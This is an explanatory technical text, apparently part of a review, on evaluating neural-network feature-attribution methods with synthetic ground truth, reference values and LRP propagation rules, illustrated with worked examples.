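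Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart in photographs, each with one of five changes: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. With r = 0.5, 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, the researchers expected nearly all the credit to fall on the changed area, but none of the five methods they tested consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its credit on areas that covered 40% of the image on average.

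This expectation is stricter than the guarantee. The rest of the photograph no longer predicts the label by itself, but it can still help a network detect the change. For example, a network may notice that one region is unusually bright by comparing it with its surroundings, which act as suppressors. The accuracy limit proves that the network needs the changed area, but the network may use other areas too. If r is above 0.5, the original content is informative again, and credit can reasonably be divided in many ways. In that case, Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to set a minimum share of credit for the changed area. For a nearly perfect model, this minimum is 1.5 − r, or 70% when r = 0.8.

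In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) copy film reviews and Wikipedia comments, insert an invented word such as "#0" or "#1", and label each copy by that word, regardless of the rest of the text. In harder versions, the word affects the label only if a second special word is present, or the order of two inserted words decides the label. The copies make each dataset 20% larger.

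They then check that a network trained with the planted words is almost perfect on new texts that all contain them, and that a network trained without them does no better than chance on the same texts. Their LSTMs and their versions of BERT, a larger language network, reached at least 99.7% accuracy when trained with the planted words, while the networks trained without them got 50%. Other words could still change the score slightly without changing the predicted class, so the researchers also used texts in which the planted word contradicted the original label. The results were very similar.

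The same method could succeed on one kind of network and fail on the other. On BERT, the size of the gradient identified the planted words with a precision of 0.87 to 1.00, meaning that nearly all the top-ranked words were planted. On LSTMs, its precision was only about 0.5 for most of the two-word shortcuts. Gradient times input had perfect precision on LSTMs for single planted words, but this fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the shortcut required a second word. On BERT, it never exceeded 0.59.

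Small settings also mattered. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. Scoring words by the length of this list, treated as a vector, worked very well on BERT, but scoring them by its average gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46. Bastings and colleagues trained each network once, so their results do not show how much these figures vary between training runs. Their test also checks only which words rank highest, because planting words does not establish how much credit each one should get.

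### Measuring importance on the trained model

Another approach is to let the model use whatever it likes and then measure what it uses. If a network's score for a bird species is 10, and falls to 6 when the beak is missing, the beak has an importance of 4. The general formula is

g = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the model's score, x is the input and g is the importance of part j. In ordinary photographs, a blanked-out beak would be as unfamiliar to the network as the butterfly's blanked-out leaf.

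*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) gets around this by using computer-drawn birds. The dataset has 50 invented species, 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each species is a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings on the same body. The software can redraw a scene without a given part, showing the background behind it instead of a blank patch. For half of the training images, it removes a random number of parts, from none to all five, so a bird without a beak is a normal input for the network. The network learns to divide its prediction equally among all the species that fit the parts still visible.

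Hesse and colleagues also checked that the networks could not get the answer from the backgrounds. With every part missing, the networks did no better than chance. For all but one of the networks tested, at least 99% of background objects were unimportant, meaning that deleting one lowered the score by less than 5%.

The formula treats each part as if it acted separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge need not be true of a real network. This is a serious limitation because of how the dataset is designed. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts but only 50 species, drawn at random, so few species differ in just one part. When a bird loses its beak, the other four parts still identify the species about 94% of the time, and when it loses its tail, which comes in nine versions, about 86% of the time. In these cases, training encourages the network to give the same answer with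 or without the part. A part could then have a low g even though the network normally uses it together with the others.

To test attribution methods, Hesse and colleagues ranked the parts by g and compared this ranking with each method's own. They rescaled the correlation so that 1 means the same ranking and 0.5 means no relation. On three standard image networks, methods that score individual pixels got between 0.51 and 0.79. Hesse and colleagues conclude either that the methods are fairly good at finding important areas but unreliable at judging how those areas compare in importance, or that a heatmap is too simple a description of the network.

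Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend the approach to other kinds of data. They turn the birds into black silhouettes, which leaves 47 species because some differed only in colour. They then convert each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording each point's distance from the centre. To find a wing's importance, they remove it from the picture and convert the result again.

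Their third task is a table with three features, each with 101 levels from 0 to 1. The correct answer is "yes" if

0.5 sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx3/2) > 0.6

The network was trained on about four million examples. A feature's importance is how much the network's output drops when that feature is lowered by one level, or 0.01. This small change keeps the altered input within the range of the training data and avoids the need to choose a value that means "absent".

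The silhouette network had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89, and the time-series model scored 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low score does not matter, because g describes whatever the model learned, right or wrong. The network for the table scored 0.98. A model that ignored the third feature could classify at most about 93% of evenly spread inputs correctly, so this network must have used all three features.

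The comparison covers nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP, a variant of SHAP for time series. Similarity in the table below is the overlap between a method's scores and g, where 1 is a perfect match. AUC measures whether a method scores relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. RISE averages the model's outputs over many randomly masked inputs, and LORE fits rules to the outputs for similar inputs. DeepLIFT traces the difference from a reference input back through the network.

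| Method | Works by altering inputs | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity | Table, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Yes | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | Yes | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP (sampled SHAP) | Yes | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| T-SHAP, regions | Yes | – | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | Yes | – | – | 0.424 | – |
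| LORE | Yes | – | – | – | 0.784 |
| Gradient | No | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | No | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | 0.636 |

### Does this ground truth favour removal methods?

For images, g is the result occlusion would give if it replaced exactly one part at a time with the background behind it. An occlusion method given the outlines of the parts would therefore get a perfect score by definition, whatever its other merits, so methods that work by removal might have an advantage.

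The results do not show a consistent advantage for removal methods. In FunnyBirds, RISE matched g best on one network, a vision transformer, with a score of 0.79. On the other two networks it came close behind Grad-CAM or integrated gradients. On the silhouettes, replacing pixels with 0 is the same operation that defines g, yet the gradient-based methods score slightly higher on similarity than the removal methods. These differences are small compared with the variation between images, so they do not establish a ranking. LIME and KernelSHAP do much better on AUC, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the software that divides the image into regions before the methods start. The software separates the bird from the background, so these methods give the background little credit, but they still divide the credit poorly among the parts of the bird.

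The time-series task cannot settle the question because all five methods tested on it work by altering inputs, but it does show that the size of the alteration matters. The reference g came from removing whole body parts. KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, and its similarity to g was close to 0. RISE masked longer stretches and did best.

On the table, the ground truth clearly favours the gradient, because lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the change is almost the same as measuring the slope. For example, if the network's score follows the formula, lowering each feature of the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) by 0.01 gives the three features 22%, 47% and 31% of the total importance. Setting each feature to 0 instead gives them 70%, 25% and 5%, because the first feature contributes most to the score but its curve is nearly flat at 0.9. A method that reported this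 second set of shares exactly would have a similarity of only 0.52 to the ground truth on this input.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both measured contributions from a reference input of 0, so their scores of about 0.64 don't show that they misdescribe the network. If Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had defined importance as the drop when a feature is set to 0, the gradient would probably have lost its lead.

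## Sensitivity, contribution and the reference value

The test on the three-feature table favoured the gradient because the test measured sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Setting the features to 0 would have measured contribution, which is a feature's share of the output, or of the difference between that output and the output for a reference input.

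Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show with a simple model how far the two can diverge. The model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, say bonds (x1) and shares (x2):

C = 1.05 · x1 + 10 · x2

Suppose the person puts $100,000 into bonds and $1,000 into shares. The predicted capital is $115,000, of which the bonds contribute $105,000 and the shares $10,000. But another dollar in bonds would add only $1.05, while another dollar in shares would add $10. So bonds have the larger contribution even though the prediction is more sensitive to shares. Sensitivities help someone decide where to put the next dollar, while contributions explain where the $115,000 comes from.

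### What each formula measures

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for the input x, xᵢ is one of the d features of x, and b is a reference input whose value bᵢ represents the absence of feature i.

The gradient of a feature is the slope of the output in that direction:

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as xᵢ moves from its current value. It needs no reference input, but it depends on the unit of xᵢ. If the investor's input were measured in thousands of dollars rather than dollars, the gradient would be 10,000 instead of 10, but the contribution would still be $10,000.

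Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient of an image network can change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. They therefore add random noise εₖ to the picture n times and average the gradients:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

The result is the sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the input instead of at a single point. Judged by eye, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies brought little improvement. Sarpong and Commey add that the formula gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model. This does not hold if the software averages the absolute values of the gradients.

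The gradient with respect to a feature can be zero even when the feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input network that computes min(x, 1), so its output rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 and would be 0 if x were 0.

Gradient times input turns the slope into an estimate of a contribution:

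xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In any other model, it assumes that the slope at the present value holds down to zero, so it still gives 0 for min(x, 1) at x = 2. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball if black pixels have the value 0, because features at 0 get no credit.

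Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there from the reference input:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from b to x. In the min(x, 1) example with b = 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. The scores suit someone who wants to know why the output for x differs from the output for b. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the need for a reference by comparing attribution with blame, since people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They recommend a reference whose output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the whole output.

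Shapley values are differences between outputs for sets of features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their values and the data supply the others. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change in value when feature i is added to S. The fraction before it is the probability that the features before i in a random ordering are exactly those in S. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output, so they suit someone asking why this prediction is higher or lower than usual.

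For large networks, researchers approximate these values. DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, runs DeepLIFT against several background examples from the data and averages the results. The averaging is sound because, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes, SHAP values for a group of background examples are the average of the values for each one separately. The individual runs are less exact, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the estimates from both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased, so more background examples would not remove all of the error.

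Expected gradients does the same with integrated gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed it because a single reference is hard to choose. With a black image as the reference, for example, integrated gradients never highlights black pixels. The formula is the average of

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ

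over references b drawn from the training data and values of α drawn between 0 and 1. If every feature acts separately, this average is exactly the Shapley value. If features act jointly, integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the joint effect differently, and more samples will not bring them together.

### One input and five sets of scores

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, explain these differences with data in which every feature matters:

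y = x1 + x2 + x3² + x4 + noise

The features are independent. x1 and x2 are normally distributed with means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. x3 is uniform between −1 and 2, and x4 is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Koenen and Wright train a network on 2,000 such examples. The formula without the noise can stand in for the network, so what the model computes is known and every score can be worked out by hand.

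For the input (0.5, 2, 1.5, 1), the output is 0.5 + 2 + 2.25 + 1 = 5.75. Only x3 needs care, because the slope of x3² is 2 · x3, which is 3 at this point.

- The gradient is therefore (1, 1, 3, 1). SmoothGrad gives the same scores apart from sampling error, because the slope of x3² changes at a steady rate and the noise cancels out.
- Gradient times input gives x3 a score of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.
- Integrated gradients from zero gives it 2.25, because the slope rises from 0 to 3 on the way, averaging 1.5 over a distance of 1.5.
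- The feature means are (0, 2, 0.5, 0.4). From there, the slope for x3 rises from 1 to 3, averaging 2 over a distance of 1, so its score is 2.
- For the Shapley values, each feature adds the same amount to every set, because the features act separately. The amount is the feature's own term minus the average of that term over the data. The average of x3² is 1, so x3 gets 2.25 − 1 = 1.25.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum | Difference the scores should add up to |
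|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | None |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 8 | 5.75 − 0 = 5.75 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 5.75 | 5.75 − 0 = 5.75 |
| Integrated gradients from the means | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 5.75 − 2.65 = 3.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 2.35 | 5.75 − 3.4 = 2.35 |

The attributions from integrated gradients and the Shapley values add up to the correct total. Gradient times input gives a total that is 2.25 too high. The whole error is in x3's attribution, because the method multiplies x3's full distance from zero by the slope at its final value.

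With zero as the reference, x2 is the second most important feature, with a score of 2 out of 5.75. With the means as the reference, it scores 0 and comes last. Both scores are correct, and the model, input and method are the same. The value of x2 accounts for 2 points of the output, but it is also exactly the average value, so it contributes nothing to the difference between this output and the output for average features. Similarly, an estate agent justifying the full price of a house might start with its floor area, but would not use an average floor area to explain why the house costs more than the average one.

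A score of 0 therefore does not show that a feature is unimportant. If x2 rose from 2 to 3, the output would rise by 1, just as it would if x1 rose by 1. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes the same effect in flood detection from radar images, where regions whose values match a constant reference can get low scores even when they are important.

Someone could even decide which feature ranks first by choosing the reference. With a reference of −2 for x1 and 0 for the others, integrated gradients gives scores of (2.5, 2, 2.25, 1), and x1 moves from last place to first. Koenen and Wright warn that people could manipulate a visualisation in this way.

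No reference value is neutral. Zero meets the recommendation of Sundararajan and colleagues, since the output there is 0, but it is an unusual input, with x2 two standard deviations below its mean. The means are more typical, but the output there is 2.65, and no example can have x4 = 0.4. Averaging over the data avoids impossible inputs but takes many more calculations.

The score for x3 also depends on the reference: it is 2 with the means and 1.25 with the data average. The difference of 0.75 is the variance of x3, since the square of the average x3 is 0.25 and the average of x3² is 1. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, prove that the two references are equivalent for linear models and, when features are independent, for models that are linear in each feature while the others stay fixed.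 A model with a squared term meets neither condition.

An engineer can also change the reference without noticing, because data is often prepared for training by subtracting the mean from each column. Zero then stands for the mean, so gradient times input gives (0.5, 0, 3, 0.6) for the same example, and x2 again gets a contribution of zero. Moving zero in this way does not affect the gradient. Engineers usually also divide each column by its standard deviation, which rescales the gradient, as any change of unit does, but leaves the contributions unchanged.

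### Twelve features that all matter

Koenen and Wright sort the methods into four groups. Prediction-sensitive methods are the gradient, its absolute value and SmoothGrad. Fixed-reference methods are gradient times input, its smoothed version and LRP, which have a built-in reference, usually zero. Reference-based methods are integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which let the user choose the reference. Shapley-based methods are DeepSHAP and expected gradients, which average over many references from the data.

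They tested the groups on synthetic tables with 12 independent features, all relevant and equally strong. The outcome was a sum of one term per feature, plus random noise. For numerical features, the term was linear, piecewise linear (with kinks) or non-continuous (with jumps). The features' means varied between −2 and 2. For categorical features with 4 or 12 levels, the effects were evenly spaced from −1 to 1.

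They trained networks with three hidden layers on each version of the data and explained 1,000 test examples. For each feature, they calculated the correlation across the test examples between the method's scores and the feature's true term in the sum. They repeated every setting 200 times. Adding a constant to a feature's scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. Integrated gradients from zero and from the means would therefore both have a correlation of 1 for every feature of the worked example, and so would gradient times input, even though it doubles the term for x3.

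The experiment also varied how the data were scaled and encoded. Numerical variables were left unscaled or given z-score scaling (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation) or max-abs scaling (divide by the largest absolute value). Categorical variables were encoded as integers (label encoding), one yes/no column per category (one-hot encoding), the same with one column left out (dummy encoding), or the digits of a binary number. When a variable took up several columns, Koenen and Wright added up the scores of those columns.

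The prediction-sensitive methods did badly on every type of effect, with unstable results for numerical features and negative correlations for categorical ones. For a linear effect with weight 1, the true term goes up and down with the feature, while the gradient is 1 for every example, so the two cannot correlate. The measured gradient varies slightly only because the network's fit is imperfect. For a squared term, the result depends on the range of the data. If x3 ranges from −1 to 2, the gradient of x3² has a correlation of 0.79 with x3², but if x3 ranges from −1 to 1, the correlation is 0.

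Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the feature means as the reference correlated strongly with the true terms throughout, as did the Shapley-based methods, with hardly any difference between them. Gradient times input and most versions of LRP came close to these methods for linear effects and categories, but were much worse and less stable for non-linear effects. One version of LRP, which weights positive and negative scores unequally, was little better than guessing for non-linear effects and dummy-encoded categories.

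Scaling mattered for methods that measure from zero. Without scaling or with max-abs scaling, their results got worse as the effects became more complicated, and label encoding caused similar trouble. Using the means as the reference fixed this. The choice of reference can matter because the network is only approximately additive and may behave erratically far from its training data. In an exactly additive model, moving the reference would only add a constant to each score, which the correlation ignores. With 12 features whose means are spread between −2 and 2, the point where all features are 0 is typically about four standard deviations from the centre of the data. A poor reference can therefore shift the scores and also make the method depend on the network's outputs for inputs unlike any it has learned from. Z-score scaling avoids both problems by putting zero at the centre of the data.

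The networks learned some datasets better than others. They explained 91% to 92% of the variance in the outcome for linear effects, as much as a linear model did. They explained 74% to 75% for piecewise linear effects, against 47% for a linear model, and 57% to 60% for non-continuous effects, against 23%. Koenen and Wright compare the scores with the terms in the data, so a low correlation may be due to the network rather than the explanation method. The comparison between methods is still fair, because they were all applied to the same networks, but the correlations understate how well the methods describe those networks.

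This matters more in their next simulation, where the 12 features have different strengths: four have a coefficient of 0.1, four have 0.4 and four have 1. In the linear case, each weak feature accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 18% for each strong one, so a network may not learn the weak features properly. Koenen and Wright therefore expect a good method to do worse on weak effects.

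The reference-based and Shapley-based methods again followed the true terms in all settings, more closely as the effects grew stronger. The Shapley-based methods did better on weak and medium effects. The gradient's correlations were spread around zero for numerical features, whatever the effect strength, and were strongly negative for yes/no features. Koenen and Wright suspect that the networks behave unusually around 0 and 1 because yes/no features take no other values in training. Gradient times input did well when the effects were at least partly linear but correlated only moderately otherwise, even for strong effects. The ordinary sampling version of SHAP, which treats the network as a black box, agreed with the reference-based and Shapley-based methods.

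### When half the features are irrelevant

Koenen and Wright then used a task with 20 features, of which only the ten even-numbered ones affected the outcome. For each test example, they ranked the features by absolute score and counted the top ten as important. They calculated the F1 score, which here is the share of the ten relevant features that made the top ten. Random scores would give an F1 of about 0.5. They averaged the results over 1,000 test examples and 500 repetitions, and varied the amount of training data.

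The gradient, which had been among the worst methods, was now among the best. It separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly for linear effects and categories, even with little training data. SmoothGrad did equally well except on categories, where the noise it adds probably blurs the differences between levels. Both also did very well on non-linear effects when training data were scarce, but the Shapley-based methods did better with more data. Outside the prediction-sensitive group, the Shapley-based methods were the most reliable, especially one version of DeepSHAP. Gradient times input and the basic version of LRP still had trouble with non-linear effects.

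The results reverse because this test compares the scores of different features in the same example, whereas the earlier simulations compared one feature's scores across examples. A constant gradient is useless for comparing examples but ideal for comparing features, because a relevant feature has a steep slope whatever its value and an irrelevant one has a slope near zero.

A contribution, by contrast, is small whenever the feature is close to its reference value. Suppose the model in the worked example also had an irrelevant feature x5, with a mean of 0, that training had accidentally given a weight of 0.05. If x5 is 1, integrated gradients from the means gives it 0.05 and gives x2 nothing, so the irrelevant feature ranks higher. The gradients, 0.05 and 1, rank x2 higher. If both features follow the same bell curve around zero and the accidental weight is a tenth of the real one, the irrelevant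 feature has the larger contribution in about 6% of examples.

The test therefore penalises scores that are correct as contributions. Whether a feature matters at all depends on the model as a whole, and Koenen and Wright themselves say that rankings for a single example cannot show which of two features is more important. Averaging the absolute contributions over many examples works better. The average distance of x2 from its mean is 0.8, so its average absolute contribution is 0.8. If x5 has the same spread, its average is 0.04.

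The gradient also did well partly because the design gave all the numerical features almost the same spread, which made their slopes comparable. Changing a relevant column's units from metres to kilometres would make its slope 1,000 times as large, and a relevant column in very small units could have a smaller slope than the accidental slope of an irrelevant one. Slopes are also poor evidence when an effect consists of jumps, because the output is flat between them. This may be why the gradient lost its lead on non-linear effects once the networks had enough data to fit them closely.

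Erion and colleagues found a similar pattern on another synthetic dataset, with correlated features. When they kept only the features with the most positive scores, the gradient got 0.096, hardly better than the 0.033 for random scores and far below the 3.731 for expected gradients. When they ranked features by absolute score, the gradient got 0.838, against 0.593 for random scores and 0.906 for expected gradients. A positive gradient means that the output would rise if the feature rose, but not that the feature's present value is raising the output. The size of the gradient still gives some idea of whether the feature matters.

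In the 20-feature test, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the means as the reference did much worse than the Shapley-based methods, although the two groups had been almost identical before. Koenen and Wright suggest that shifted scores may have upset the rankings, or that averaging over many references may give irrelevant features scores closer to zero. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Erion and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients in 17 of their 18 tests, but only by 3.731 to 3.667 in the example above. All the tests use the same kind of synthetic data, so they are not independent confirmations.

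### How much of the disagreement comes from the reference value?

Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different reference values, not because some methods are better than others. They argue that, apart from plain gradients, the methods produce much the same pattern of scores for each feature, and that the differences appear only in feature rankings.

They also show this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with a network that predicts who will reoffend within two years. Each feature's scores from different methods correlated strongly across defendants, except for the scores from plain gradients. But the methods often disagreed on how the features ranked for each defendant and on which two ranked highest.

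The worked example confirms that the reference alone can have this effect. For integrated gradients, switching from zero to the means subtracts 2 from every score of x2 and leaves the scores of x1 unchanged. Each feature's scores under the two references are perfectly correlated, but for examples drawn from Koenen and Wright's distributions, the two references rank x1 and x2 in opposite orders of importance about 49% of the time, which is close to chance.

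That shows how much disagreement a reference can cause, but not how much of the disagreement seen in practice comes from it. Their synthetic data exclude the main rival explanation, interactions between features, because every outcome is a sum of separate terms. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, did the opposite, keeping the reference data fixed and letting interactions vary. They compared SHAP with partial dependence, which averages the output over the data while holding one feature at its value, and with permutation importance, which replaces one feature with values from other examples. They prove that the three give identical scores for an additive model, up to a constant for partial dependence, so any disagreement between them must come from interactions.

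*GRANITE*, which Wright also co-authored, treats interactions and dependence between features as the two main sources of disagreement. Its example is the model 3 · x1 · x2 + x3 + 2 · x4, in which x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x1 averages 0. Suppose both x1 and x2 are 1. Knowing x1 alone does not change the expected output, because x2 could have either sign, so a method that scores x1 by itself gives it 0. If the other features are already known, x1 adds 3. The Shapley value splits the joint effect and gives x1 a score of 1.5. All three scores use the same reference data, so the choice of reference does not explain the difference.

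In the same model, x4 tends to be higher when x3 is 1 than when it is −1. If x4 is 1, its own term contributes 2. A method that fills in x3 with values typical for that x4 adds about 0.76, because x3 is then more likely to be 1, and gives x4 a score of 2.76. Whether this counts as a difference in reference values depends partly on definition. *GRANITE* groups a fixed reference, the data average and the typical values given the known features as ways of removing a feature. On that reading, Koenen and Wright have identified part of one of the two sources, and their data could not have revealed the rest because none of the features are correlated.

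Even on additive models, some disagreement does not come from the reference. In the worked example, gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero have the same reference but give x3 scores of 4.5 and 2.25. The correlation test cannot detect this difference, because doubled scores are still perfectly correlated with the originals.

Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion of single pixels on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using zero as the reference for both. For an image of a 0, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion did not. When they removed pixels in the order each method ranked them, the output changed faster at first with the ranking from occlusion, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more with the ranking from integrated gradients. They infer that occlusion is better at finding pixels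 that matter individually and integrated gradients at finding pixels that matter together. However, they prove that if the model is linear, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion all give the same scores for a reference of zero.

The COMPAS result is also weaker support than it first appears. Koenen and Wright z-scored the numerical columns before training, so zero and the mean were the same value for those columns. The methods could still use different references for the categorical columns, and using the mean as the reference still differs from averaging over the data when effects are curved. But the reference had fewer ways to cause disagreement than in the worked example, and the rankings still conflicted. A more direct test would give every method the same reference and check whether the rankings then agree.

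The reference value still matters, and it even affects how researchers rank the methods. A common test removes the highest-scoring features one by one, or adds them back, and tracks the model's output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that which method wins depends heavily on the value that replaces a removed feature.

Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they used simple data and only dense networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, but they point out that dense layers are also a building block of convolutional networks and of the attention networks behind language models. Other parts of those networks can still make methods disagree. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT closely matched integrated gradients on most of their networks but failed to give meaningful scores on LSTMs, whose gates multiply one signal by another. Attention also multiplies signals,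 and additive data leave out joint effects such as the product of two inputs.

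## Rules for passing relevance back through a network

Besides a reference value, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a rule for passing relevance backward through the network, and two of its rules can assign scores of opposite sign to the same feature.

### One neuron under several rules

Most of the networks in this section use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron j multiplies each activation aᵢ from the layer below by a weight wᵢⱼ, and adds a constant bⱼ, its bias:

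zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Neuron j has activation aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ). LRP first runs the network forward to compute these values. It then gives the output neuron a relevance equal to the score f(x) and passes this relevance back, layer by layer, to the inputs. A neuron that feeds several others receives a share of relevance from each.

The basic rule, LRP-0 (some papers write LRP-z), divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to zⱼ:

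Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A simple example is f = ReLU(x1 − x2) at the input (3, 1). The value of z is 3 − 1 = 2, so the output is 2. The inputs' shares of z are 3/2 and −1/2, so their scores are (3, −1).

If positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to 0 and the fractions become enormous. With LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network, Rⱼ is usually tiny in such cases too, but it need not be if the layers above use another rule. LRP-ε therefore adds a small constant to the denominator:

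Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.5, the scores become (2.4, −0.8). They add up to 1.6 because the constant absorbs the other 0.4. In practice, ε is often much smaller.

LRP-αβ treats positive and negative inputs separately. Write (·)⁺ for the positive part of a number and (·)⁻ for the negative part. Without biases, the rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻ ] · Rⱼ

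Each of the two fractions sums to 1 over the inputs, so the total stays the same as long as α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0 the rule ignores negative inputs, and the scores are (2, 0). With α = 2 and β = 1 they are (4, −2).

Setting x2 to 0 raises the output from 2 to 3, so x2 was lowering it by 1. LRP-0 matches this effect by giving x2 a score of −1, while α1β0 gives it 0 and α2β1 gives it −2. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 2, which matches the α1β0 score for x1 but not the LRP-0 score of 3. The two effects, 2 and −1, add up to 1, so no rule whose scores sum to the output of 2 can match both.

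### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input. The proof works down from the output. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the output with respect to aⱼ. The output neuron has relevance f(x), which is its activation times a gradient of 1. Now suppose that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ for every neuron in some layer. If the neuron is active, aⱼ equals zⱼ, so dividing Rⱼ by zⱼ leaves gⱼ. Inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on. LRP-0 then becomes

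Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ

with the sum over the active neurons. By the chain rule this sum is gᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ, and the same step applies one layer further down. At the inputs it gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Without biases, these scores also add up to the output. If a bias counts towards zⱼ, the equality still holds, but some of the relevance goes to the bias instead of the inputs. For example, the function min(x, 1) from the previous section can be written as the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive, so LRP-0 gives x a score of 0, as gradient times input does, and the entire output goes to the bias of 1.

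The argument also requires an activation function whose output equals its input times its slope, such as ReLU. A sigmoid, which maps every number to between 0 and 1, lacks this property, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-0 gives different results from the other methods on networks that use it.

### Deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for a root point near each neuron's input where the neuron's relevance would be 0. It then multiplies the difference between the input and the root point by the gradient. If the inputs cannot be negative, it usually finds the root point by shrinking only the inputs that increase the neuron's output. In the small example, this lowers x1 from 3 to 1 and leaves x2 at 1, so the root point is (1, 1) and the difference is (2, 0). Multiplying by the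 gradient, (1, −1), gives scores of (2, 0).

These are the α1β0 scores. The rule measures x2 from its present value, so x2 contributes nothing and its score is zero. In a deep network every neuron has its own root point, so the final scores no longer measure the distance from any single reference input.

DeepLIFT uses one reference input for the whole network and compares every neuron's activation with its activation on that reference. It has two rules for a ReLU. The rescale rule divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its input, and uses this ratio in place of the gradient. For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a reference of 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. x therefore gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full output, whereas LRP-0 gave it 0. With a reference of 0 and no biases, the rescale rule and LRP-0 agree, so the earlier example gives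 (3, −1) again.

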